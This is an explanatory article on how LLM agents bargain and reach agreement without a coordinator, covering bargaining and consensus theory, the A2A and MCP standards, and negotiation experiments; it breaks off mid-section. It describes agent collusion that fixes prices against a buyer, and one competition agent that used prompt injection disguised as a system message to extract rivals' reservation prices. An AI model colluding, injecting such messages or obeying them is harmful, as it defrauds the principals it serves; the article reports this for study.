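# How LLM agents negotiate without a coordinator: agreement, conflict and interaction effects

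## What it means for AI agents to negotiate without a coordinator

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to generate new text. An LLM agent uses such a model to pursue a goal over several steps. It sends messages, uses software tools such as a database or a payment service, reads the results and chooses its next step. The person or organisation it acts for is called its principal. Agents with different principals may need to agree on a price or a delivery date, and agents with the same principal may need to divide up a job. In decentralised negotiation, they do this by exchanging messages among themselves, with no coordinator to decide for them or see the whole negotiation.

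### A sale with two private limits

Suppose a buyer would pay up to 80 for an item and the seller needs at least 50. These figures are their reservation values, the worst prices they would accept. A sale creates a total gain, or surplus, of 80 − 50 = 30, and the price determines how they split it. At 60, the buyer gains 20 and the seller gains 10, while at 75, the buyer gains 5 and the seller gains 25. If they don't agree, the negotiation ends in an impasse and neither gains anything.

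An impasse is sometimes the right result. If the seller had needed at least 90, no price would have suited both sides. An observer cannot tell whether a failed negotiation was a mistake without knowing both reservation values.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes negotiation between agents in general terms. Each agent *i* has a private valuation *v_i*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. A protocol specifies which kinds of message the agents may send, such as offers, counter-offers and acceptances, whose turn it is, and what ends the exchange. The exchange produces an outcome *o*, which may be an impasse (no deal). The outcome is individually rational if *v_i*(*o*) ≥ *v_i*(no deal) for every agent. Its efficiency is the sum of the agents' valuations of *o* divided by the largest sum that any outcome could give.

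In the example, a sale at price *p* is worth 80 − *p* to the buyer and *p* − 50 to the seller. These add up to 30 whatever *p* is, so every sale has an efficiency of 1 and an impasse has an efficiency of 0. Sales at 45, 65 and 79 are equally efficient, even though the sale at 45 leaves the seller 5 worse off than no sale. Efficiency therefore measures only whether the agents obtained the gain. Economists have tried to work out how agents ought to share it using formal bargaining solutions.

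### Why people do without a coordinator

A coordinator that knew both limits would settle this sale by checking that 80 is more than 50 and setting a price of 65. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, call the general pattern centralised control, in which a manager agent breaks a task into parts, hands them to worker agents and combines the results. Under decentralised control, the agents deal with one another as peers, either directly or through a shared environment. In hybrid designs, each team organises its own work while a central agent coordinates the teams.

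The most practical reason to give up the coordinator is that the agents may belong to different owners. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes an assistant at Eon, a cloud data company. One root agent picks a specialist for each question and assembles the reply, and about twenty specialists run inside the same service. This works because Eon owns all of them. But a customer may want to plug in an agent that its own team built, on software Eon does not run and with source code Eon will never see. Eon's root agent can still send that agent a question, but it cannot direct how the agent answers.

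Private information is a less obvious reason to negotiate without a coordinator, because a coordinator does not remove the problem. Suppose a buyer will pay up to 80, a seller will accept as little as 50, and a coordinator asks both for their limits and splits the difference. If both are honest, the price is 65. If the buyer reports 60 instead, the price falls to 55 and the buyer saves 10. The seller has the same motive to exaggerate, and if the buyer reports 60 while the seller reports 70, the coordinator finds no deal even though there was a surplus of 30. Economists call a procedure strategy-proof when honesty is each party's best course whatever the others do, and splitting the difference is not strategy-proof. The buyer must also trust the coordinator not to disclose its true limit.

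*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says that a single principal may prefer many agents to one because parts of a task must happen separately and at the same time, because one agent in charge of everything would face an intractable problem, or because the others can carry on when one fails. The paper also points out that agents that share a goal and can communicate can coordinate easily, since one can announce what it will do and the rest can adjust. This method does not carry over to agents with separate principals, since a seller's agent has no reason to go along when a buyer's agent announces that the price will be 51.

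### From fixed message types to open dialogue

Computer scientists built negotiating software long before LLMs. Their agents exchanged messages in formal languages, chiefly KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and its successor FIPA-ACL, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Every FIPA-ACL message carried a label, called the performative, that identified the kind of act, such as a request. Protocols governed the order of messages. In the Contract Net protocol, for example, an agent could divide a task and assign the parts to other agents. For bargaining, designers gave each agent an explicit utility function, which is a formula that scores every outcome, and a strategy for making offers. Bădică and colleagues credit this approach with clarity, since designers could analyse an interaction before running it. But the systems were brittle, because all the agents needed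 the same vocabulary in advance and coped badly with anything their designers had not foreseen.

An LLM agent can write "Find out how much item 66A costs!", an example from the same paper, and leave the receiving agent to work out that this is a request. In the 80/50 sale, an older type of buyer program could offer 55 and receive an acceptance, a refusal or another number. An LLM agent can justify an offer of 55 by pointing out a scratch on the item, ask for free delivery, or mention another seller. This may let it reach a deal that a price-only protocol could not express, but it may also reveal that its budget is 80. And when it writes that it "could perhaps do 65", the seller's agent has to guess whether that is a binding offer.

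The utility function has also moved into the prompt, the written instructions the agent starts from, perhaps as no more than a line about valuing long-term relationships over short-term gain. The same prompt can lead to different replies on different runs, which makes formal analysis in advance much harder. According to Bădică and colleagues, researchers from the older tradition also complain that developers tune LLMs to answer a user, not to deal with other agents, so many systems labelled "multi-agent" lack the autonomy and social interaction the label implies. Only experiments can show whether that matters for bargaining.

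### What MCP and A2A specify

Agents still need a channel for dialogue, and two open standards now provide one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects independent agents to each other. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) illustrates the difference with a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. The restaurant's agent reads its own stock list through MCP. It then uses A2A to ask suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times, and a supplier's agent may offer a substitute.

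An A2A exchange begins with discovery. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, normally at a standard web address. This machine-readable file lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. In the 80/50 sale, the buyer's agent would fetch the seller's card and send a message offering 55. The seller's agent could answer directly or open a task, which is a unit of work with its own identifier and a defined state. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists the possible states. A task can be submitted or working, it can pause until the other side supplies input or authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The agents can haggle by using the pause for input. The seller's agent asks for 75 and waits, the buyer's agent replies with 62, and they continue until the task reaches one of its four end states, after which it accepts no more messages.

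This machinery works the same way at any price, so a sale at 45, 65 or 79 ends as a completed task. If the task ends as rejected, the state does not show whether the agents missed a surplus of 30 or had none to find. Albayaydh and Zhao write that the two standards "specify transport and discovery, not strategic correctness", and they propose a software layer that would check messages against the rules of a bargaining protocol before delivery. Jones and Blount describe two existing add-ons for commerce, one that structures the checkout and one that carries proof that the purchase was authorised. Neither protects a principal who authorised spending up to 80 from paying 79 to a seller who would have taken 50.

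Both standards are in use and still changing. MCP's specification of 28 July 2026 made each request self-contained instead of part of a session. When the specification was released, the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for MCP's main software kits. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets out the maintainers' plan for two releases a year. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and in August joined MCP under the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. By mid-November its stable version was 1.0.1, and version 1.1 was a release candidate. The division of labour between the two standards may shift, since *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists messaging for agents and agent identity among MCP's priorities.

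It is harder to establish how much real bargaining runs over A2A. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the standard and lists uses in production, including Huawei's phone assistant, which passes jobs to agents inside apps. In *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, the developer Marc Dougherty (2026) finds that usage remains low and that even state-of-the-art work with several agents still takes place on a single machine. The two accounts are compatible because the number of backers does not show how heavily the standard is used. Huawei's case is also more delegation than negotiation. The closest example to the 80/50 sale on the foundation's list is a Google Cloud and PayPal project in which shopping agents and merchants' agents communicate over A2A about products, prices and orders.

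### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but make incompatible choices. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early LLM, on different driving rules. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned to pull over to the left, which was presented as the Indian convention. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 of 40 after it. Either rule would have worked if both models had followed it. The models are old, and agents with time to talk could have agreed on a side, so the result applies mainly to encounters where agents can't talk first.

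Conflict arises when the agents' goals differ. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly as any outcome that could be improved for one party without harming another, provided that the parties' interests at least partly overlap. By this definition, an impasse in the 80/50 sale is a conflict even if both agents stay polite, because they want different prices but would both benefit from a sale, which they lose by holding out. If the principals want different things, agents that serve them perfectly still inherit the disagreement.

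Collusion is unwanted cooperation, usually secret, at the expense of someone outside the agreement. If a buyer has two competing sellers, each with a reservation value of 50, competition should push the price down towards 50. If the sellers' agents agree between themselves on 75, the buyer still buys, and every message in the sale looks like successful bargaining. Agents can also collude without exchanging messages. Hammond and colleagues cite the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt self-adjusting pricing algorithms widely in 2017 and investigators linked adoption to a 28% rise in margins in local duopolies. Those were pricing programs, not LLM agents, but they show why a high rate of agreement is not necessarily a good outcome.

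The distinction matters because better models may not reduce all three problems. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to recede as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse, because they come from the agents' goals and a more capable agent pursues its goals more effectively. All three can be interaction effects, which arise from how agents' actions combine and can't be seen in any single agent's behaviour. Each driving model followed the rule it had learned, and inspecting either one alone would have revealed no fault.

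### Two senses of visibility

What agents can see of each other is separate from what the people responsible can see of the agents. Visibility between agents covers the other side's values, limits and reasons, and A2A keeps it low by design. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the standard treats the other agent as opaque, so a client gets the card, the task and its states, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The buyer's agent will not learn of the seller's 50 unless the seller's agent discloses it or the buyer's agent infers it from the offers.

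Visibility to overseers covers the agents' messages, their actions and the joint result. It can differ from visibility between agents. For example, a marketplace may record every message between two agents that don't know each other's limits, or two agents may tell each other everything they know while their principals see only an invoice. Even a complete record of messages may omit relevant information, since the figure of 50 may be in the seller's prompt and never appear in the conversation.

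Eon had trouble with oversight even though most of the agents were its own. Its engineers found that A2A had no proper field for who was asking a question and carried too little information about an answer's origin for a second person to check it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation account, the missing information about origins was the biggest gap, and the engineers wrote an extension to fill it. They could also pass along the asker's identity because Eon controlled both ends. Two separate companies whose agents bargain with each other would find this harder. Jones and Blount note that both sides must understand a required extension before an interaction can proceed, so the companies would first have to agree on what record to keep.

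## What bargaining and consensus theory predicts

Decades before LLM agents existed, economists worked out how ideal parties would bargain, and computer scientists worked out how a group of machines could agree when some of them are faulty. Researchers now compare the behavior of LLM agents with these results. Every result rests on assumptions about what the parties know and want, so when an agent departs from a prediction, either the agent made a mistake or an assumption did not hold.

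### Nash's solution

Nash (1950) asked in *The Bargaining Problem* how much two people should each expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully aware of each other's preferences. In the 80/50 sale, the buyer would know about the seller's 50 and the seller would know about the buyer's 80.

Nash listed conditions that a sensible outcome should meet, rather than modelling the offers themselves, and looked for a rule that meets them all. The outcome should not leave both parties worse off than another available deal would, which rules out an impasse whenever both could gain. If the possible gains look the same from either side, both parties should gain equally. The outcome should not change if deals the parties would not have chosen are removed, or if either party measures its gains in different units. Nash proved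 that the only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, each measured from what that party would get without a deal.

At a price *p*, the product is (80 − *p*)(*p* − 50). It is 200 at a price of 60 and 125 at 75. Its maximum is 225, at a price of 65, where each side gains 15.

The even split depends on both sides valuing money in proportion to its amount. If the buyer is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its gain, the product becomes √(80 − *p*) × (*p* − 50), which peaks at a price of 70. Gains can also be uneven when the two sides have no money to equalize them. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter nine small objects. In the best swap, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5.

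The condition about ruled-out deals is the easiest to dispute. Suppose a regulation caps the price at 70. Nash's solution stays at 65, which is still allowed. But the seller can now gain at most 20, while the buyer can still gain up to 30, which arguably weakens the seller's position. Giving each side the same fraction of its best possible gain would lower the price to 62, so an LLM agent that settles at 62 under such a cap is not necessarily bargaining badly.

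### Rubinstein's alternating offers

In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a bargaining procedure in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer. The rounds can continue indefinitely, but each side values a gain less the later it comes. Each has a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so a gain of 10 in the next round is worth only 10δ now. Both sides know each other's limits and discount factors.

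Rubinstein looked for strategies that remain sensible at every point in the exchange, including points the parties never reach. This excludes empty threats. A buyer may offer 51 and threaten to refuse anything else, but if the seller counters with 60, the buyer would rather accept than lose a gain of 20. The seller can therefore ignore the threat.

Let *x* be the share of the surplus that the first mover keeps when it makes the offer, and *y* the share that the second mover keeps when its own turn comes. The first mover has to leave the other side as much as waiting a round would be worth to it, so 1 − *x* = δ₂*y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*. Solving the two equations gives

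*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first mover's share is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526. In the 80/50 sale, that is 15.79 of the surplus of 30. The price is 64.21 if the buyer makes the first offer and 65.79 if the seller does. The other side accepts the remaining 14.21 at once, because refusing would bring it 15.79 a round later, which is worth the same 14.21 now. As both sides become more patient, the advantage of going first shrinks and the price approaches the Nash price of 65. Albayaydh and Zhao can therefore treat the two results as essentially one solution and use it as the benchmark for their bargaining task.

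Unequal patience matters more than who goes first. If the seller moves first and has a discount factor of 0.9, while the buyer's is 0.8, the seller's share rises to 0.714 and the price to 71.43. The form of the cost of delay matters too. Suppose each round costs the buyer a fixed 1 and the seller a fixed 2, perhaps because their agents pay different fees for each message. A buyer who moves first then takes the whole surplus, and the price is 50. An experimenter comparing LLM agents with Rubinstein's prediction has to tell the agents what delay costs, because his model does not give a price without that information.

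### Zeuthen's rule for who concedes

Real negotiators usually start far apart and move towards each other. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes rules for this process. In each round, both agents make a proposal at the same time. An agent may repeat its last proposal or replace it with one that the other agent likes better. They reach agreement when either agent likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own, and the negotiation fails if both repeat their last proposals in the same round.

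These rules don't specify which agent should concede. Zeuthen (1930) answered this in *Problems of Monopoly and Economic Warfare*, and Endriss restates his answer for software agents. Each agent measures its willingness to risk conflict by dividing its loss from accepting the other's proposal by its loss if the talks failed. The agent with the lower figure should concede.

Suppose the seller asks 75 and the buyer offers 60. The seller would gain 25 at its own price and 10 at the buyer's, so its figure is (25 − 10)/25 = 0.6. The buyer would gain 20 at its own price and 5 at the seller's, so its figure is (20 − 5)/20 = 0.75. The seller has to concede because its figure is lower.

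Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, gave the rule a firmer basis. As Endriss explains it, the seller can accept 60 and gain 10 for certain, or hold out for 75 and gain 25 if the buyer gives in. If *q* is the probability that the buyer refuses, holding out is worth 25(1 − *q*), which exceeds 10 only when *q* is below 0.6. The same calculation for the buyer gives 0.75. These figures are the highest risks of breakdown each side will accept, and the side with the lower figure, here the seller, gives way. The economist Rasmusen explains even splits with a similar intuition, that whoever has the bigger share would lose more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

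A concession should be large enough that only the other agent has to move next. If both agents always make the smallest whole-number concession that achieves this, the sale goes as follows.

| Seller asks | Buyer offers | Seller's figure | Buyer's figure | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Seller |
| 69 | 60 | 0.47 | 0.45 | Buyer |
| 69 | 62 | 0.37 | 0.39 | Seller |
| 67 | 62 | 0.29 | 0.28 | Buyer |
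| 67 | 64 | 0.18 | 0.19 | Seller |
| 65 | 64 | 0.07 | 0.06 | Buyer |
| 65 | 65 | | | Agreement |

They finish at Nash's price. The agent with the lower figure always has the proposal with the smaller product of gains. At the start, the seller's proposal of 75 gives a product of 125 and the buyer's proposal of 60 gives 200. Every concession raises the smaller product, so the proposals move towards the maximum, which is at Nash's price. Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, credits Harsanyi with showing that Zeuthen's theory and Nash's lead to the same outcome.

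The rule has a weak point near the end. If the seller asks 66 and the buyer offers 64, both figures are 0.125 and both should concede. An agent that expects the other to concede does better by not conceding, but if neither concedes, they lose the whole 30. Endriss notes that the agents can solve this by choosing at random whether to concede, though they will then sometimes fail to agree. A more basic difficulty is that the seller needs to know about the buyer's 80 to work out the buyer's figure of 0.75, and in most real sales it does not.

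### Private limits and missed deals

When the limits are private, rational parties sometimes miss a deal that would have helped both. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can prevent this in general. For one buyer, one seller and one item, they showed that no procedure produces a sale in exactly those cases where the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The theorem assumes that each side knows its own value and treats the other's as a random draw from a range in which any value is possible. The two draws are independent and the ranges overlap. Both sides care only about their expected gain in money, both can stay out if they expect to lose, and no outsider contributes money.

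This includes open-ended conversation, because the proof uses the revelation principle. For any way of bargaining, a mediator could ask both parties for their values in confidence and then carry out their best strategies for them. Lying to the mediator would amount to switching to a different strategy in the original negotiation, so neither party would gain from it. Every way of bargaining therefore has an equivalent in which both parties report honestly. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that none of these honest versions is fully efficient, so no other procedure is either.

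To see how large the loss is, suppose that each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson found a linear equilibrium of this game, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In this equilibrium, a seller with value *s* names ⅔*s* + 25, and a buyer with value *b* names ⅔*b* + 8⅓.

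In the 80/50 sale, the seller names 58.3 and the buyer names 61.7, so they trade at 60. A buyer with a value of 70 would name 55, which is below the seller's 58.3, so they would not trade and would miss a surplus of 20. In this equilibrium, a sale happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25, a quarter of the range. Naming 55 is still the buyer's best choice, because the extra sales won by a higher figure would not make up for paying more in every sale it would have made anyway.

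About 44% of worthwhile sales fail in this way, but these are the sales that would gain the parties least, so they still obtain about 84% of the total possible surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary procedure does better on average in this case without a subsidy. Achieving every worthwhile sale would require a subsidy of 16.7 per meeting, one sixth of the range, which equals the average surplus a meeting could create. A profit-seeking broker would block more sales, including the 80/50 sale, because its best policy allows a sale only when the values differ by at least 50.

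In experiments where LLM agents keep their limits secret, some impasses are therefore the normal result of sensible bargaining. If a pair of agents made every worthwhile sale under the theorem's conditions, at least one of them could have gained more for its principal by bargaining harder.

The theorem also depends on conditions that an experiment can easily fail to meet. If everyone knows that the buyer's value is between 70 and 90 and the seller's is between 40 and 60, a fixed price of 65 always works. The result can also fail when only a few values are possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3, where trading at 2 whenever both are willing is fully efficient. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dispute the assumption about money. They show that efficient trade becomes possible if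 the parties are sufficiently risk-averse, or if their wealth affects their preferences strongly enough, and they argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can suffice. It is unclear how much risk aversion to attribute to an LLM agent, and therefore how many impasses to expect.

### Focal points and task allocation

The 80/50 sale mixes conflict with common interest. In a preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls a reader who had thought the two were separable until he read the book. Schelling also studied how people coordinate when they cannot talk. They often succeed by choosing an answer that stands out to everyone, which he called a focal point. For example, two agents that have to name the same time of day without talking are more likely to match if they choose noon than if they choose 10:37.

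Focal points also matter in bargaining, because many prices would suit both sides and they have to settle on one. The midpoint between their limits is an obvious candidate, but when the limits are private, neither side knows that it is 65. They can only use the midpoint between their offers. If the seller asks 75 and the buyer offers 60, that midpoint is 67.5. If the seller opens at 95 instead, it rises to 77.5, so an agent that tends to split the difference is easy to exploit.

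To divide up work, agents need a procedure more than a shared hunch. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) sets out one for networks of computers with no central control. A computer with a job to hand out acts as its manager and sends the others an announcement with a brief description of the job, the eligibility requirements, what a bid should contain and a deadline. The others rank the announcements they receive and bid on the jobs that suit them. The manager awards the contract to one of the bidders, which may then split the job and act as manager for its parts.

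Smith's example is a network that tracks vehicles. Sensor stations favor a nearby manager so that their messages get through. Each station waits until just before the deadline of the nearest manager it has heard from, then bids to that manager. The managers choose among the bids to get sensors of different types spread well across an area. Smith counts this mutual selection, in which each side uses its own criteria, as a defining part of negotiation.

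The computers in Smith's network are solving one problem together, so they have no reason to misrepresent themselves, but contractors with separate owners do. Suppose three contractors could do a job at costs of 40, 55 and 60, and the lowest bid wins. If the winner receives what it bid, the cheapest contractor has a reason to bid 54. In a Vickrey auction, the winner receives the second-lowest bid instead, so the cheapest contractor gets 55 whether it bids 40 or 54, and the procedure is strategy-proof. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because the manager wants the job done in any case and pays the extra 15 above the contractor's cost.

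A contract joins two agents at a time, but some improvements need more than two. Endriss describes three agents in a circle, each holding its second choice of item. Each agent's first choice is with the neighbour on its left, and its last choice is with the neighbour on its right. Any swap between two agents would give one its first choice and the other its last, so the other would refuse. If all three pass their items to the right, each gets its first choice.

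In larger groups, it is unclear what counts as a concession, and Endriss compares seven definitions. The weakest requires only that a new proposal be better for at least one other member, so an agent can alternate forever between proposals that please different members. Under the other six, the process always ends. Liveness means that a group reaches a decision instead of stalling. Validity is a separate property, which means that the rules allow the decision.

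### Agreement when some members are faulty

Some groups only need everyone to hold the same information, and even this is hard if a member tells different things to different people. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that three processors cannot guarantee agreement if one of them is faulty, although computer scientists had generally assumed that they could.

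In their set-up, each processor has a private value and sends messages to the others one at a time. Messages arrive reliably, and the receiver always knows who sent them. All the working processors must end up with the same list of everyone's values. The list must give the correct value for each working processor, but it can give any value for a faulty one.

Suppose agents A, B and C tell each other which days they can deliver. C tells A "Monday" and tells B "Tuesday". When A checks with B, B truthfully reports that C said Tuesday. A now knows that either B or C is lying but can't tell which, and B has the same problem. More rounds of messages do not help, because C can keep both stories consistent.

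A fourth agent, D, makes the problem solvable. Suppose C tells A and B "Monday" and tells D "Tuesday". The other three then tell each other what they heard. Each has two reports of Monday and one of Tuesday, so they all record Monday. If C had told each of them a different day, no day would have a majority, and all three would record that C had no valid answer.

In general, agreement among *N* members is possible if and only if *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1, where *B* is the number of faulty members. To prove that agreement is impossible in a smaller group, Pease and colleagues divided the group into three blocs of at most *B* members, which stand in the same relation as A, B and C. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, retold the result as a story about generals, some of them traitors, who besiege a city and communicate by messenger. More than two thirds of the generals must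 be loyal for agreement to be possible. A member that may behave in any way, including to prevent agreement, has been called Byzantine ever since.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) lists two further bounds. Exact agreement takes at least *B* + 1 rounds of messages, so a group needs at least seven members and three rounds to withstand two Byzantine members. If some members cannot message each other directly, the network must also stay connected after any 2*B* members are removed. Seven agents in a ring fail this test even for one Byzantine member, since removing two of them can split the ring.

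Pease and colleagues proved that agreement is possible with any number of faulty members if members sign their messages and nobody can alter a signed message. If C signs "Monday" to A and "Tuesday" to B, A and B can show each other the two signed messages. But a signature shows only who sent a message, so these methods don't stop a member from telling everyone the same lie. If the buyer in the 80/50 sale falsely tells everyone that its limit is 60, the group will agree that the buyer said 60.

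The bounds also concern what a suitable procedure can achieve, but agents may not follow one. Anand and Pappas found that groups running on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, often failed to agree even when *N* was well above 3*B* + 1.

### Where LLM agents may differ

All the bargaining results assume stable preferences. An LLM agent gets its preferences from a prompt and then reads messages the other side has written to change its mind. In the example where the seller asks 75 and the buyer offers 60, suppose the seller's description persuades the buyer's agent that the item is worth 90. The agent's willingness to risk conflict falls from 0.75 to (30 − 15)/30 = 0.5, which is below the seller's 0.6. The buyer now concedes instead of the seller, even though the item is still worth only 80 to the buyer's principal.

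The results also assume correct calculation. Rubinstein's bargainers reason through an endless series of possible counter-offers, and those in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game weigh each price against every value that the other side might have. Albayaydh and Zhao cite earlier research in which language models often accepted offers that were plainly worse than an available alternative. Even in the Vickrey auction, where bidders need only state their own value, one of the two models they tested bid its exact value in just 3.3% of trials, while the other did so in every trial. In group decisions, an agent that garbles a message while passing it on counts towards *B* as much as one that lies.

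Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that each party's limit is private and that a party reveals it only if this serves its interests. An LLM agent may simply mention its limit. The effect depends on the bargaining procedure. If the seller can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, a buyer's agent that reveals its value of 80 may end up paying 79. In the game where both sides name a price at once, the leak does less harm and can even save a sale. If the seller learns of the 80 without the buyer knowing, it can predict the buyer's bid of 61.7 and ask for almost exactly that, which raises the price from 60 to just under 61.7. If the buyer's value is 70, the seller can predict the bid of 55 and ask for slightly less, so a sale that would otherwise have failed goes through at about 55.

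Finally, these models do not account for tone. An offer of 60 is the same move whether it comes with a compliment or an insult. This may not hold for LLM agents, according to Albayaydh and Zhao, because developers train most of them on human judgements of their answers. This training tends to make models agreeable, so an agent may concede early or accept the other side's account of what is fair. In Rubinstein's model, such an agent would behave as if it were less patient than it is. A buyer's agent that acts as though its discount factor were 0.8 when it is 0.9 will pay 71.43 to a seller who moves first, instead of 65.79.

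## Experiments with two agents bargaining

### Warmth, dominance and preparation

MIT researchers held a worldwide competition between LLM agents and found that tone, which the bargaining models leave out, was associated with clear differences in results. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked participants to write prompts for negotiating agents and then paired every agent with every other. An early version of the study covered about 120,000 negotiations. The final version, published in *PNAS* in 2026, covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

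All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their prompts. Participants practised on the sale of a used lamp, then submitted their agents to a sale they had not seen, in which the item was a used table. The final round had three scenarios. In the first, a buyer and a seller haggled over a chair, and as in the 80/50 sale, whatever one side gained on the price the other lost. In the other two, a landlord and a tenant, and a recruiter and a job candidate, negotiated over several issues. Here the two sides could increase their combined value, for example if a candidate who cared mostly about salary let the recruiter choose the starting date in return for more pay. The organisers scored each agent on the value it claimed for itself, the total value it created with its counterpart, the impression it left and the number of turns it needed.

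Many participants expected a ruthless agent to do best, as MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports. To check, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate from 0 to 100 how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness, sympathy and attention to the other side's needs. They then fitted a regression with warmth and dominance (roughly, assertiveness) as the only predictors:

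outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error.

The coefficient β₁ is the change in the outcome for each extra point of warmth at the same level of dominance. A logistic version of the equation predicts whether the agents reached a deal.

Warm agents reached deals more often, both over the chair and in the cases with several issues, and their counterparts rated the experience more highly. In the cases with several issues, warm agents also earned more points and created more total value. Warmth helped them mainly by preventing impasses, since warm agents earned less than cold ones when negotiations ended in a deal. Dominant agents claimed more in those negotiations.

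Suppose, for example, that a cold buyer's agent in the 80/50 sale pays 62 when it gets a deal, but closes only 60% of its sales. Its average gain is 0.6 × (80 − 62) = 10.8. A warm agent that pays 66 and closes 90% of its sales gains 0.9 × (80 − 66) = 12.6 on average, even though it gains less in every sale that both agents complete.

Two extreme agents from the competition fit this pattern. MIT Sloan describes one called "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned by listening to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and creating it.

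These are correlations, since the researchers didn't randomly assign warmth to the prompts, and participants who asked for empathy may have written better prompts in other ways too. Another limitation is that GPT-4o-mini rated the experience by filling in a questionnaire on behalf of each counterpart. The researchers partly addressed this by having people negotiate with the agents. The people's ratings correlated moderately with the model-generated ones (0.54).

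Preparation also helped. Before bargaining, the overall winner, NegoMate, reasoned step by step about its objectives, the importance of each issue and the point at which it should walk away. Negotiation textbooks have long recommended this preparation, but people rarely do all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues report that an agent of this type earned the most points in the cases with several issues and left the second-best impression of all the agents. Its prompt also included an instruction to hide its reasoning from the other side.

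### Leaked limits

NegoMate had good reason to hide its reasoning, because a rival agent, "Inject+Voss", specialised in extracting private information. Inject+Voss used prompt injection, which means placing text in a message so that the receiving model treats it as an instruction. It sent what looked like a system message asking the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". A buyer's agent in the 80/50 sale might have answered 55, 65 and 80. Inject+Voss could then respond to any offer below 80 by asking "how am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

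The agent ranked among the best at claiming value, but in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which lowered its overall score. A seller might gladly accept that tradeoff in a one-off sale. The competition included only one-off encounters, so it doesn't show how much such a reputation would hurt a seller whose buyers return. The result also shows a weakness in only one model, GPT-4o-mini, because every victim ran on it.

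Theory already predicted that the other side would benefit from knowing a negotiator's limit. The competition showed that an agent can leak this limit even when its principal has not been careless, because the other side's offers and its attempts to reprogram the agent arrive through the same channel.

### Anchors and early concessions

The MIT results cannot show how much the choice of model matters, because every competitor used the same one. It may matter more than the prompt. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a trial in which agents traded books, changing the model altered the outcomes more than changing the instructions did. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading models directly. Each played both buyer and seller against all five, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations.

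The agents knew their own limits and the item's past prices, but not each other's limits. They could chat freely, but made binding offers through a separate tool, so neither side had to guess which prices were real offers. In some negotiations, no price was within both agents' limits.

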